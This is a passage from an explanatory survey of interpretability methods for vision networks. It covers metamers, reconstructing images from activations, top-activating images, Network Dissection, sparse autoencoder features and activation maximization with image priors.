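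The researchers started from noise and changed it until its activations at a chosen stage matched those of a photograph, without requiring the result to look natural. Activations at later stages then matched too, because the network computes them only from earlier stages. The researchers kept an image only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its activations were much closer to the photograph's than expected by chance on three separate measures.

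People sorted the photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Asking whether a photograph and its metamer looked identical would have been too strict a test, because people can notice differences that don't matter for recognising an object. If a network discarded only the information that people also discard when recognising objects, people should still have been able to recognise its metamers.

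For all ten visual networks in the main comparison, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and came close to chance at the latest stages, although the networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's answers showed no reliable pattern. Other ways of running the search changed how the metamers looked but left them hard for people to recognise. Networks trained without labels gave the same result. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still did worse than the networks.

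These metamers are only a sample of the images that match. The original photograph produces the same activations, and people recognise it easily. The experiment therefore shows that many unrecognisable images produce the same late-stage activations as recognisable ones, and that a search starting from noise tends to find the unrecognisable ones.

Part of the reason is specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people could recognise a network's metamers to about the same extent as other networks could, which suggests that each network has invariances of its own beyond those the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this idea by matching each image to several networks at once, switching between them every few steps, so that the image couldn't depend on the quirks of any single one. Ensemble metamers from late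 layers could look natural and recognisable, while those made for one network remained unrecognisable.

The reconstructed image also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search for images to which a network is invariant. For the late layers of a standard network, the search found images that were farther from the reference photograph than metamers were, but that other networks classified much more accurately. An image farther from the original can evidently keep more of its recognisable content.

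Mahendran and Vedaldi had argued that how these representations behave on unnatural images is of comparatively little interest, because people use them on natural ones. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a classifier handles ordinary photographs. It is a less convincing reply to Feather and colleagues, who were testing whether networks share the invariances of human vision, and it doesn't address natural-looking images that have the same activations.

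### Comparing newer encoders

Many recent vision systems are built around an encoder, a network such as CLIP that turns an image into vectors for other networks to use. A vision transformer encoder produces one vector for each patch of the image. It can turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 by 14 vectors of 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has colour values, so a shortage of numbers can't explain any loss of detail.

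Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, used decoders to compare such encoders. They trained each decoder on 115,000 photographs with a squared pixel error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox had done. But they scored each reconstruction by passing it and the original through CLIP or another encoder and measuring how similar the resulting vectors were. A reconstruction does well on this third measure of error if it keeps what the scoring encoder responds to, even if individual pixels are off.

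The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP learns only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, predict hidden parts of an image, and produce consistent outputs for the same image. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 scored higher at all four image sizes. One of the two scoring encoders was itself a SigLIP2 model, which might have biased its scores, but the other, CLIP, gave the same ranking. The result supports the view that encoders trained only to match captions keep less visual detail, although the two encoders also learned from different selections of the same data, one in English and one multilingual.

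Allakhverdov and colleagues also used the decoder to test how SigLIP2 encodes colour. They took 1,024 photographs, swapped the red and blue values in each, and looked for a single matrix that turns each patch's vector in the original into its vector in the swapped version. They required the matrix to preserve lengths and to be its own inverse, as the colour swap is. Such a matrix leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the others. When they applied it to the vectors of new photographs, the decoder produced images with red and blue swapped.

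A general linear map could also add colour to greyscale photographs. It worked for skin, grass and sky, whose colours vary little, so this again shows that a property can be predictable without being recorded. The colour swap is stronger evidence that the encoder stores colour in an orderly way, because the decoder was trained without the matrix. It is not known whether a network that uses these vectors for another task would rely on those directions.

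### Recovering images from disturbed activations

In *Readout Representation* (2025), Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani asked how much a layer's activations can change before the image can no longer be recovered from them. They added random noise to the activations, then searched for the image whose activations best matched the noisy values. They measured changes by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation, so 0 means the patterns match perfectly and 1 means they are uncorrelated.

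Activations in the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional classifier, could be moved to a distance of 0.7, leaving a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals, and the image could still be recovered to within 0.1 of the original pixels. Lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, behaved similarly, as did the lower layers of CLIP.

A small model helps explain this. It has 100 units that together encode a single number between 0 and 1, with each unit responding most strongly to a different value. Real inputs can produce only the activation patterns along a thin curve, and random noise mostly pushes a pattern away from that curve rather than along it. The nearest point on the curve therefore tends to stay near the right number. A layer with many more activations than it needs to describe natural images would tolerate noise for the same reason. The researchers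 found that larger layers usually tolerated more noise, though less consistently at greater depth.

Onoo and colleagues call the largest tolerable distance the representation size. In VGG19 it was larger for correctly classified photographs than for misclassified ones, particularly in later layers, but they compared only eight of each. Images of pure noise had a representation size of zero at every layer. The search may have contributed to that result, because it usually represented the image in a way that discourages fine noise. Tests with random disturbances are also a poor guide to the effect of carefully chosen ones, which can do far more damage at the same distance.

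### Pictures from single channels

In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) tried to show what individual channels contribute. The method runs a photograph through the classifier, keeps one deep channel's activations and sets the rest to zero. It then sends these values backwards through the network's derivatives at that photograph to produce a picture for that channel. Between stages, small corrections rescale and shift each map of values. Training adjusts only these scales and shifts, to make the weighted sum of all the channels' pictures resemble the photograph.

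On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the combined picture reached a structural similarity of 41.7, where identical images score 100. A decoder of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox used reached 15.9, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search reached 7.5. The comparison is uneven because the method uses information that the deep layer's activations don't contain. Its derivatives depend on which rectifiers the photograph switched on in every earlier layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi had made the same point about deconvolutional projection, an earlier method that reuses the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers.

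Shu finds that pictures reconstructed from single deep channels show the whole scene, including the background, and concludes that the channels share scene content. Some of the scene content in these pictures may instead have come from the derivatives of earlier layers, which follow the outlines of the photograph whichever channel one starts from. Shu's controls show that untrained corrections give poor reconstructions, but they don't rule this out.

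Shu also examined how the classifier combines the channels. The sum of the pictures for channels with positive weights in a class score showed both object and background, and so did the sum for channels with negative weights. In the total of the two sums, much of the background cancelled and the object stood out. The method worked less well on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where the reconstructions had a correlation of only 0.217 with the photographs and the total didn't make the object stand out.

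Shu also removed channels to test whether the pictures were related to the classifier's output. Shu ranked the channels by how much of their picture's energy fell on the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat, then used that ranking for all the Birman test photographs. With 70% of the channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail-heavy channels went first, 0.83 if the order was random, and 0.88 if they went last. Shu used the pictures only to choose which channels to remove, so the evidence about which channels the classifier uses comes from the removal.

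### Recoverable information that the classifier ignores

A network can keep all the information in an image while using only some of it to classify the image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier in which every step is reversible, so running it backwards from its full output recovers any image exactly. The output has as many numbers as the input, but only the first 1,000, which are the ImageNet class scores, determine the label. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of ordinary networks such as VGG19, at 28.7%.

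The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored outputs from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The researchers could pair practically any visible content with any set of scores, and the images looked fairly natural, so the objection that nobody cares about noise-like images is weaker here.

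The effect doesn't require exact reversal. Using gradient descent to match the scores of a ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier, also produced images with the content of one photograph and approximately the scores of another.

An artificial task showed that the ignored outputs can hold evidence about the class. The classifier told with perfect accuracy whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. Jacobsen and colleagues could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's predictions. A second classifier, trained only on the ignored outputs, didn't fail in the same way.

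They attribute the failure to the usual training loss, which rewards scores that predict the label but doesn't reward using every available clue. If fur texture already identifies the dogs in the training set, using the shape of the head as well does little to lower the loss. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored outputs, and train the main network to prevent it from succeeding, which pushes the evidence into the scores. They prove that the scores then retain all the information about the class, under assumptions about how new images may differ from the training images.

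Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes to the image were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

If a decoder can recover a property from a layer, and couldn't have guessed it from other content, then images that differ in that property produce different activations there. Later layers could use the difference, but they may not. Even AlexNet's class scores contain the colour of an apple mostly in parts that don't affect which class comes first. Establishing that colour affects the label requires changing the colour and checking the label. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with their three apples and concluded that colour can matter a great deal.

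A failed reconstruction proves little, just as a blurred face did when researchers inverted a name. The strongest evidence from inversion is a pair of different images with the same activations. The differences between them can't affect anything the network computes from that layer onwards. This holds exactly in the reversible network, but in ordinary networks the activations match only approximately. Later layers can amplify the small difference that remains, so researchers still have to check that the outputs agree.

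## Finding the natural images that most excite a unit

Inverting a layer reveals little about any one of its units. The simplest way to study a single unit is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite it most.

### Running the search

The researcher chooses a set of images, usually held out of training, and records the unit's activation for each. The few images with the highest activations give an estimate of what most excites the unit. The search needs no gradient or image prior, and it returns only real photographs.

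If the unit is a channel in a convolutional layer, the researcher has to reduce its map of activations to a single number before sorting the images. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) compares summing the map with taking its largest value. Summing favours images in which a pattern occurs in many places, which suits low-level patterns. Taking the largest value favours images with one strong occurrence, which suits higher-level patterns.

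Ranking images by the average of a unit's activation map rather than its maximum can change what the unit appears to respond to. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a method that aligns parts of a representation with named concepts. When the researchers applied it to the second layer, the top images for "bed" shared warm colours when ranked by the average, but seemed to share boundaries between colours when ranked by the maximum.

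In a convolutional network, an activation depends only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field, so researchers can also use the position of the maximum to decide where to crop. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) reports an early search of about 10 million image regions. For each of 20 units, the paper shows the 24 regions with the highest activations and outlines the receptive field in white.

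Much of a unit's receptive field may have little effect on its activation. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the part that matters. They made about 5,000 copies of each top image, covered a different 11-by-11-pixel patch in each copy, and mapped how much the activation changed. They then centred these maps on the point of strongest activation and averaged them over the unit's top images. In the last pooling layer of a network built like AlexNet, the receptive field was 195 pixels across in theory but only about 72 in practice, or 14% of the area. In the first pooling layer, the two widths were 19 and 18 pixels.

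### What the top images leave out

The search can only find patterns that appear in the images searched, the same limit the neurophysiologists faced with their stocks of images. If a pattern occurs in one photograph in a million, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images have about a 5% chance of including it.

Even in a very large set, the best photograph can excite a unit far less than the unit's maximum. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, ran more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs through a close copy of AlexNet. For one class score, the best photograph gave an activation of 40.55, while an image they synthesised gave 72.42. Their synthesised images also beat the best photograph for the vast majority of units they tested in other layers and networks. The shortfall matters less to someone who only wants to know how a unit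 responds to ordinary photographs.

Keeping only the top few images can also hide some of what excites a unit. Suppose a unit's activations average 10 for dog faces and 8 for wheels, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the set contains 1,000 images of each, the top nine will almost certainly all be dog faces, although wheels excite the unit 80% as strongly on average. Wheels can also be missing because they are rare. If the unit responded equally to both but the set had 20 dog faces for every wheel, the top nine would contain no wheels about 64% of the time. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) is about units like this, which respond to several types of feature.

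Researchers can check for this by looking further down the ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which generates descriptions of units automatically, tested its descriptions on images drawn at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The descriptions mostly fitted the top 0.1%, but many images in the wider samples showed quite different things. Descriptions of low-level properties such as colour fitted the wider samples better.

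Some of that decline is unavoidable. Each class makes up 0.1% of the ImageNet validation set, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of matching photographs after the top 0.1%. The images ranked next may show a second thing the unit responds to, or may only be the least bad matches that remain.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Even a cropped photograph contains several things that could have excited the unit. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network to send the unit's activation back through the layers and show what in the photograph produced it.

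They first run the photograph forwards and record which position held the largest value in every max-pooling window. They call these records switches. They then keep the activation they want to explain, set all others in its layer to zero, and work down towards the pixels by repeating three operations:

1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position recorded by the switch and fills the rest of the window with zeros. If a window held 1, 7, 2 and 4, pooling kept the 7, so the returning value goes where the 7 was.
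2. Rectification removes negative values, so that the reconstructed activations, like those in the forward pass, are never negative.
3. Filtering uses the transposed filters. Each number adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by that number, to the map below. This is the same as convolving with the filter flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result looks like a small piece of the photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. Zeiler and Fergus used ImageNet validation photographs to make these pictures for the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed, and placed the corresponding patch of the photograph beside each picture.

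The nine patches for one channel in the fifth layer seem to have little in common. Their projections show that the channel was responding to grass in the background, not to the foreground objects. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a shared object.

The pictures also show a progression from simple patterns to whole objects through the network's layers. Channels in the second layer respond to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Channels in the third respond to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Some in the fourth respond to dog faces or birds' legs, and some in the fifth respond to whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

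Zeiler and Fergus used the pictures to redesign AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second-layer pictures contained artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer moving its filters 4 pixels at a time. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels across and the step from 4 pixels to 2.

The new network's top five guesses missed the correct class for 16.5% of validation photographs, down from 18.1% for a copy of AlexNet. The new network also connected two groups of filters that AlexNet keeps partly separate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first-layer changes. Still, the pictures helped identify a specific fault and a plausible repair, which most visualisations don't do.

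### How the projection relates to the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues compared the projection with the gradient of the activation, one operation at a time, and showed that the two computations are almost the same.

The two methods agree on convolution and max pooling. For a convolution, the chain rule also gives a convolution with the flipped filter. For max pooling, only the largest value in a window affects the output, so the gradient goes entirely to that value's position, which the switch records.

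The gradient and the deconvolutional network differ at rectification. Suppose a rectifier received the values 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass, and the signals coming back are −4, 5 and 6. The gradient keeps the signals whose forward values were positive, which gives −4, 0 and 6. The deconvolutional network keeps the signals that are themselves positive, which gives 0, 5 and 6.

The projection dropped the −4, which came from something that lowered the activation. It kept the 5, although the rectifier had output zero at that position and so contributed nothing. A projection can therefore omit evidence against a feature and include structure that did not contribute to the activation. The gradient has neither problem, and researchers can compute it for any layer, including the class scores.

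Both pictures depend on the photograph as well as the unit. The grass in the projections is good evidence about those nine photographs, but a researcher would have to remove the grass and measure the activation again to learn whether it is necessary. Zeiler and Fergus ran checks of this kind on a few other images by covering parts of them with a grey square.

### Object detectors in a scene classifier

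Zhou and colleagues used the images that most excite a network's units to study what the network learns beyond its training labels. They compared a network trained on ImageNet objects with one of the same design trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network was trained without object labels.

Paid workers viewed the 60 images that most excited each unit, with the responsible region picked out. They named what the images had in common, marked any that didn't fit, and assigned the name to one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the name.

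Many units in the scene network's last pooling layer seemed to detect objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to a particular kind of lamp. The object network had 15 units that responded to dogs, which are common among ImageNet's classes. Units in the later layers were more likely to respond to objects in the scene network than in the object network.

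A scene classifier might detect an object because the object is common or because it helps to tell scenes apart. The number of units that detected each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a separate set of scene photographs. It had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the object was the most informative one for identifying a scene, which favours the second explanation.

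Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the classifier depends on these objects. They removed labelled objects from a photograph one by one, each time choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the classifier got the scene wrong. Of the simplest bedroom images it still recognised, 87% contained the bed but only 21% contained a window.

Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 115 did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that textures or parts also carry information about the scene. The workers saw only the top 60 images, so a name such as "lamp" describes a unit's strongest responses and may not cover its weaker ones.

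### Labelling units automatically

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' judgements with a comparison against labelled images. They combined several collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and added colour names automatically. The combined dataset covers 1,197 concepts.

For each unit, Network Dissection finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. For each concept, it counts the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, then divides by the number of pixels that are marked, labelled or both. A perfect match scores 1. A unit counts as a detector if its highest score exceeds 0.04, and it takes the name of the concept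 with that score.

That threshold is low for calling a unit a "detector". If a unit marks 100,000 pixels, a concept covers 150,000 and the two share 10,000, the score is 10,000 / 240,000, or about 0.042. The unit passes although 90% of its marked pixels lie outside the concept. Because each unit marks a fixed 0.5% of the pixels, no unit can pass for a concept that covers too many of them. If a concept covers 20% of the pixels, the score can't exceed 0.025, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

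*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compares the automatic names with human descriptions for a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, and breaks the results down by type. The table shows the number of units for which people had accepted a human description, and the last column gives the share of those units whose automatic names people also accepted.

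| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted description | Colour, texture or material | Part, object or scene | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2nd | 126 of 256 | 100 | 26 | 56% |
| 3rd | 247 of 384 | 110 | 137 | 54% |
| 4th | 258 of 384 | 100 | 158 | 59% |
| 5th | 194 of 256 | 43 | 151 | 71% |

The counts support the progression that Zeiler and Fergus described, from simple patterns to objects. They also show that the third layer of this network already has more units for objects than for textures.

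People accepted the human descriptions more often, between 76% and 91% of the time. The automatic names did worst in the first layer because the collection has few suitable words for simple patterns. For one unit that people described as "horizontal lines", the method chose "crosswalk". A unit that responds to something outside the 1,197 concepts gets a low score even if it responds consistently, so a low score doesn't show that a unit is meaningless.

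Giving each unit one name also hides mixed responses. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. A name may be too specific, too. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, the names of 117 of the 256 units in its fifth layer changed, and in 96 of these the old and new concepts shared a similar shape, texture or colour. One unit's name changed from white dogs to waterfalls. It may be that the unit responded to some pale texture both before and after retraining, and that its name depended on which pale things were common in the training photographs.

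Automatic scoring made it practical to compare whole networks. A network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect from its input. Bau and colleagues also used the scores to compare single units with random mixtures of units, and the mixtures matched far fewer concepts.

### Top patches in transformers

Researchers still use top images to study vision transformers, but they often collect them for the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary. Because a transformer has a vector for each patch of the image, researchers can rank patches as well as whole images.

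*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports human descriptions of about 6,600 such features from every layer of three transformers. Features in early layers often respond to only a few patches in an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image gives little idea of what excited them. Many of these features are easy to interpret from their top patches. One responds to an L-shaped corner, but only when the corner lies within a single patch. Another feature, in a later layer, responds to the foreheads of various animals. As in convolutional networks, the features progress from colours and lines to objects.

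Cropping is less reliable in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. Attention lets every patch receive information from every other patch, so the cause of an activation may lie far from the patch where it appears. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they named "Despair" whose strongest activation was on a patch of floor. They traced the activation back to the input and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

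To test this tracing, they started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original in order of importance. The activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by traced contribution than by activation. They also inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the active patches and the cause were rare in the first layers and reached about 14% in layer 22. The most active patch is therefore still a reasonable place to look for most features, though judging a mismatch by eye is subjective.

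### Where to cut the ranking

Any list of top images depends on a cut-off. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that this makes the chosen examples unstable. When high activations are rare, many of the images above the cut-off are only just above it, so moving it slightly can change which images are chosen.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues propose weighting every image by exp(β*s*), where *s* is its activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. A cut-off of 8 would include an image with activation 8.01 and exclude one with 7.99, but with β = 1 their weights differ by only 2%. They prove that, for the same average activation, the weighted distribution is at least as close to the distribution of natural images as the distribution produced by a cut-off.

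In a two-dimensional toy example, they raised the target average activation slightly and measured how much probability moved. With a cut-off, between 1.7% and 3.5% moved, compared with 1.3% to 1.9% under weighting. The cut-off was up to about twice as sensitive, but the change was small either way. They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the cut-off can make the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, infinite. An infinite value doesn't imply a large change, because this measure becomes infinite whenever one distribution excludes something the other allows, however little probability is involved.

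For a fixed set of photographs, showing the top ten examples instead of the top nine only adds one. The examples are more likely to change substantially when the ranking changes. Zeiler and Fergus saw this when they tracked a channel's strongest activation through training. The picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now excited the channel most.

Weighting doesn't solve the problem for a finite set either, since a large β puts nearly all the weight on a few images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues therefore generate new images. Their raters found these easier to interpret than images from two other generation methods, but they did not rate top photographs, so the study doesn't measure how much the cut-off harms interpretation.

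There is better evidence that researchers lose something by discarding images with low activations. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, note that the images that activate a feature most can't separate properties that usually occur together, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra examples for a sparse autoencoder feature, then asked it which of two new images would activate the feature more. These images were similar overall but had very different activations.

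Top examples alone led to the right answer 66.3% of the time for photographs of birds and features from DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. Guessing would give 50%. Adding examples with low activations raised accuracy to 73.0%. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of image collection and network, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, whose classes differ in more obvious ways than species of bird or models of car.

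## Synthesising an image that excites a unit

Activation maximization can change an image in any way that raises the activation, so it isn't limited to the photographs in a collection. When the target is a class score, researchers know what the image should show, but a hidden unit has no class name to check the image against. Researchers can therefore easily mistake an artefact of the search for something the unit detects.

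### Nine starts, one pattern

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched images of a fixed length for the one that most activated a unit. They measured the activation before the unit's non-linear step and set the length to the average for the training images. Without a fixed length, the search could keep raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

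The search starts from random pixels. Each round moves the image a step along the gradient and rescales it to the fixed length, until the activation hardly rises any more. For a first-layer unit, as for the linear two-pixel score, the resulting image is a multiple of the unit's weights, so the method adds information only from the second layer onwards.

Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit. Most led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations, which surprised the researchers because a third-layer unit could have many local maxima. Even for the rectified two-pixel score, the result depended on the starting point.

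The networks were small, with three hidden layers each, and learned without labels from either 28-by-28-pixel digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They used a smooth S-shaped function instead of rectification. The gradient of a second-layer unit is then a sum of first-layer filters, each weighted by its connection to the unit times the slope of its S-curve. As long as no first-layer unit is near a flat end of its curve, the gradient points in roughly the same direction at every image. This may partly explain why the results from different starts agreed.

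The agreement disappeared when Erhan and colleagues moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels. They suspected that larger images were too varied for one pattern to describe a unit. AlexNet takes in almost 400 times as many values as such a patch. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) ran the search from different starts on a close copy of AlexNet. The images varied more in later layers, with a large jump at the first fully connected layer.

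### Why plain ascent gives noise

On a large network, following the gradient without an image prior usually produces fine, high-contrast noise. Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. In the first layer of their networks, the activations of the five filters for the coarsest edges averaged 90, and those of the five for the finest averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds needs weights about 17 times larger for the fine ones. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so each step changes the image's fine patterns much more than its coarse ones.

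According to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the spacing of the filters also contributes. AlexNet's 11-pixel first-layer filters move 4 pixels at a time, so between four and nine filter positions cover each pixel away from the border. This makes the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular grid. Pooling has a similar effect.

Still, the noisy image does strongly activate the unit. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that networks can use fine patterns that people don't recognise. An image prior that removes all such patterns may therefore remove something the unit depends on.

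### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues followed each gradient step with an operation *r* that makes the image slightly more natural:

*x* ← *r*(*x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*)

Here *a* is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The operation can shrink all pixel values slightly, which works like the length penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used. It can also blur the image, which removes fine patterns, or clip it by resetting some pixels to the average colour. Clipping keeps the search from filling the background with fragments that each raise the activation a little. The researchers clipped either the pixels with small values or those that contributed little to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient.

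They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by eye. The one they used most blurred the image every four steps and shrank its pixel values very slightly, without clipping. Another reset 90% of the pixels. Because they chose settings that made the pictures recognisable, those pictures are weak evidence that the units detect recognisable things.

The synthesised images did add some information that the top photographs lacked, though. The nine photographs that most excited one channel in the fifth layer all showed dog faces. But when the researchers pointed a webcam at a scene with a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers, and its synthesised images partly show that response.

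### Random shifts and waves

Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues discouraged noise while still allowing fine detail, partly by transforming the image at random before each gradient step. They shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Suppose a checkerboard of single pixels raises a unit's activation by 1. Shifting it by one pixel swaps the bright and dark squares, so if the unit is roughly linear and depends on exact alignment, the checkerboard would lower the activation by 1. These effects cancel over many random shifts, but a broad shape keeps its effect because shifting hardly changes it.

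Olah and colleagues also described the image as a sum of waves, its Fourier components, and adjusted the waves instead of the pixels. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural images, so the method gives them larger multipliers. If a wave's strength is its coefficient *z* times a multiplier *w*, a plain gradient step changes *z* in proportion to *w* and the image in proportion to *w*². With *w* = 10 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine one, the same gradient changes the coarse wave 100 times as much. The optimiser they used evens out the step sizes in *z*, which would bring that ratio closer to 10.

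As in Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution scheme, the search can still produce any image, but it may reach a different maximum first. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether a plain search would eventually reach the same images, because the unit's activation was still rising slowly after very many steps.

Zhu and Cangelosi applied a Fourier method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. In the convolutional network MobileNet, the pictures progress from edges through honeycombs and grids to textures like fur and eyes. The transformer's first two layers give dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns are complex and spread across the whole image. Zhu and Cangelosi interpreted these pictures by eye, without testing whether their descriptions predict what excites the units.

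### A learned image generator

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) restricted the search to images that a second network can produce. This generator, *G*, turns a code *y* into an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a layer in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The training rewarded images that matched the original photographs in their pixels and in the activations they produced, and that another network classified as real photographs.

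The search leaves both networks unchanged and looks for the code that maximises

*a*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖

The gradient runs from the unit back to the image and then through the generator to the code. Generators trained on convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, perhaps because each number in such a code controls only a small part of the image. The generator trained on the first fully connected layer worked best, and its pictures looked far more like photographs than earlier ones did.

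For hidden units in a scene classifier, the synthesised pictures mostly matched the descriptions people had given after looking at the photographs that most excited each unit. The picture for a unit that responded to television screens also showed people on the screens. The method was poor at faces, and the pictures got worse for networks whose design differed more from CaffeNet's.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a picture synthesised for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the network uses the grass. This inference is weaker with a learned generator than with a simple prior. The generator learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it may add grass to any picture of one.

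### Fixing the strength of every wave

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the 2017 Fourier method did not work well on newer networks. Its pictures for a vision transformer's classes contained much more fine detail than ImageNet photographs do, a problem they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

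Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and lets the search change only the phases. Erhan and colleagues fixed only the image's length. MACO fixes the length too, because an image's squared length is proportional to the sum of its squared magnitudes. Fel and colleagues chose to vary the phases because people rely on them much more than on magnitudes to recognise objects.

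The researchers made pictures for 500 class scores of a ResNet, using both MACO and the 2017 method, and showed them to six other classifiers. The classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of the MACO pictures and between 20% and 64% of the others. In a study, 174 people had to choose which of two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, excited a class unit more. MACO pictures for the unit helped them choose correctly more often than pictures from the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than no pictures.

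Fel and colleagues also measured the trade-off between how strongly an image excites a unit and how natural it looks. MACO normally adds noise to the image and crops it at random during the search. For one transformer, the resulting images had an average class score of about 5.1. Removing the cropping raised the score to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. The same changes increased a standard measure of distance from real photographs from 208 to 299 and then 325.

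Fixed magnitudes also rule out some real photographs. A photograph filled with regular stripes has most of its strength in a few waves, so MACO can't produce it, even for a unit that responds only to such stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need frequencies that differ from those of natural images.

### Several facets of one unit

A search that produces one image can mix several things that excite a unit or show only one of them. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* describes a way to separate them by starting searches from different images. For a hidden unit, the researchers take the 1,000 validation images or patches that excite it most and group them by their activations in the unit's layer. They average the 15 images nearest each group's centre and start a search from each blurred average.

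In the first two layers of an AlexNet-like network, the resulting pictures looked much alike. From the third layer on they differed, first in rotation and colour, and in later layers in the number and type of objects. The researchers fix the number of groups in advance, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many facets a unit has. The method also can't start from anything absent from the validation images.

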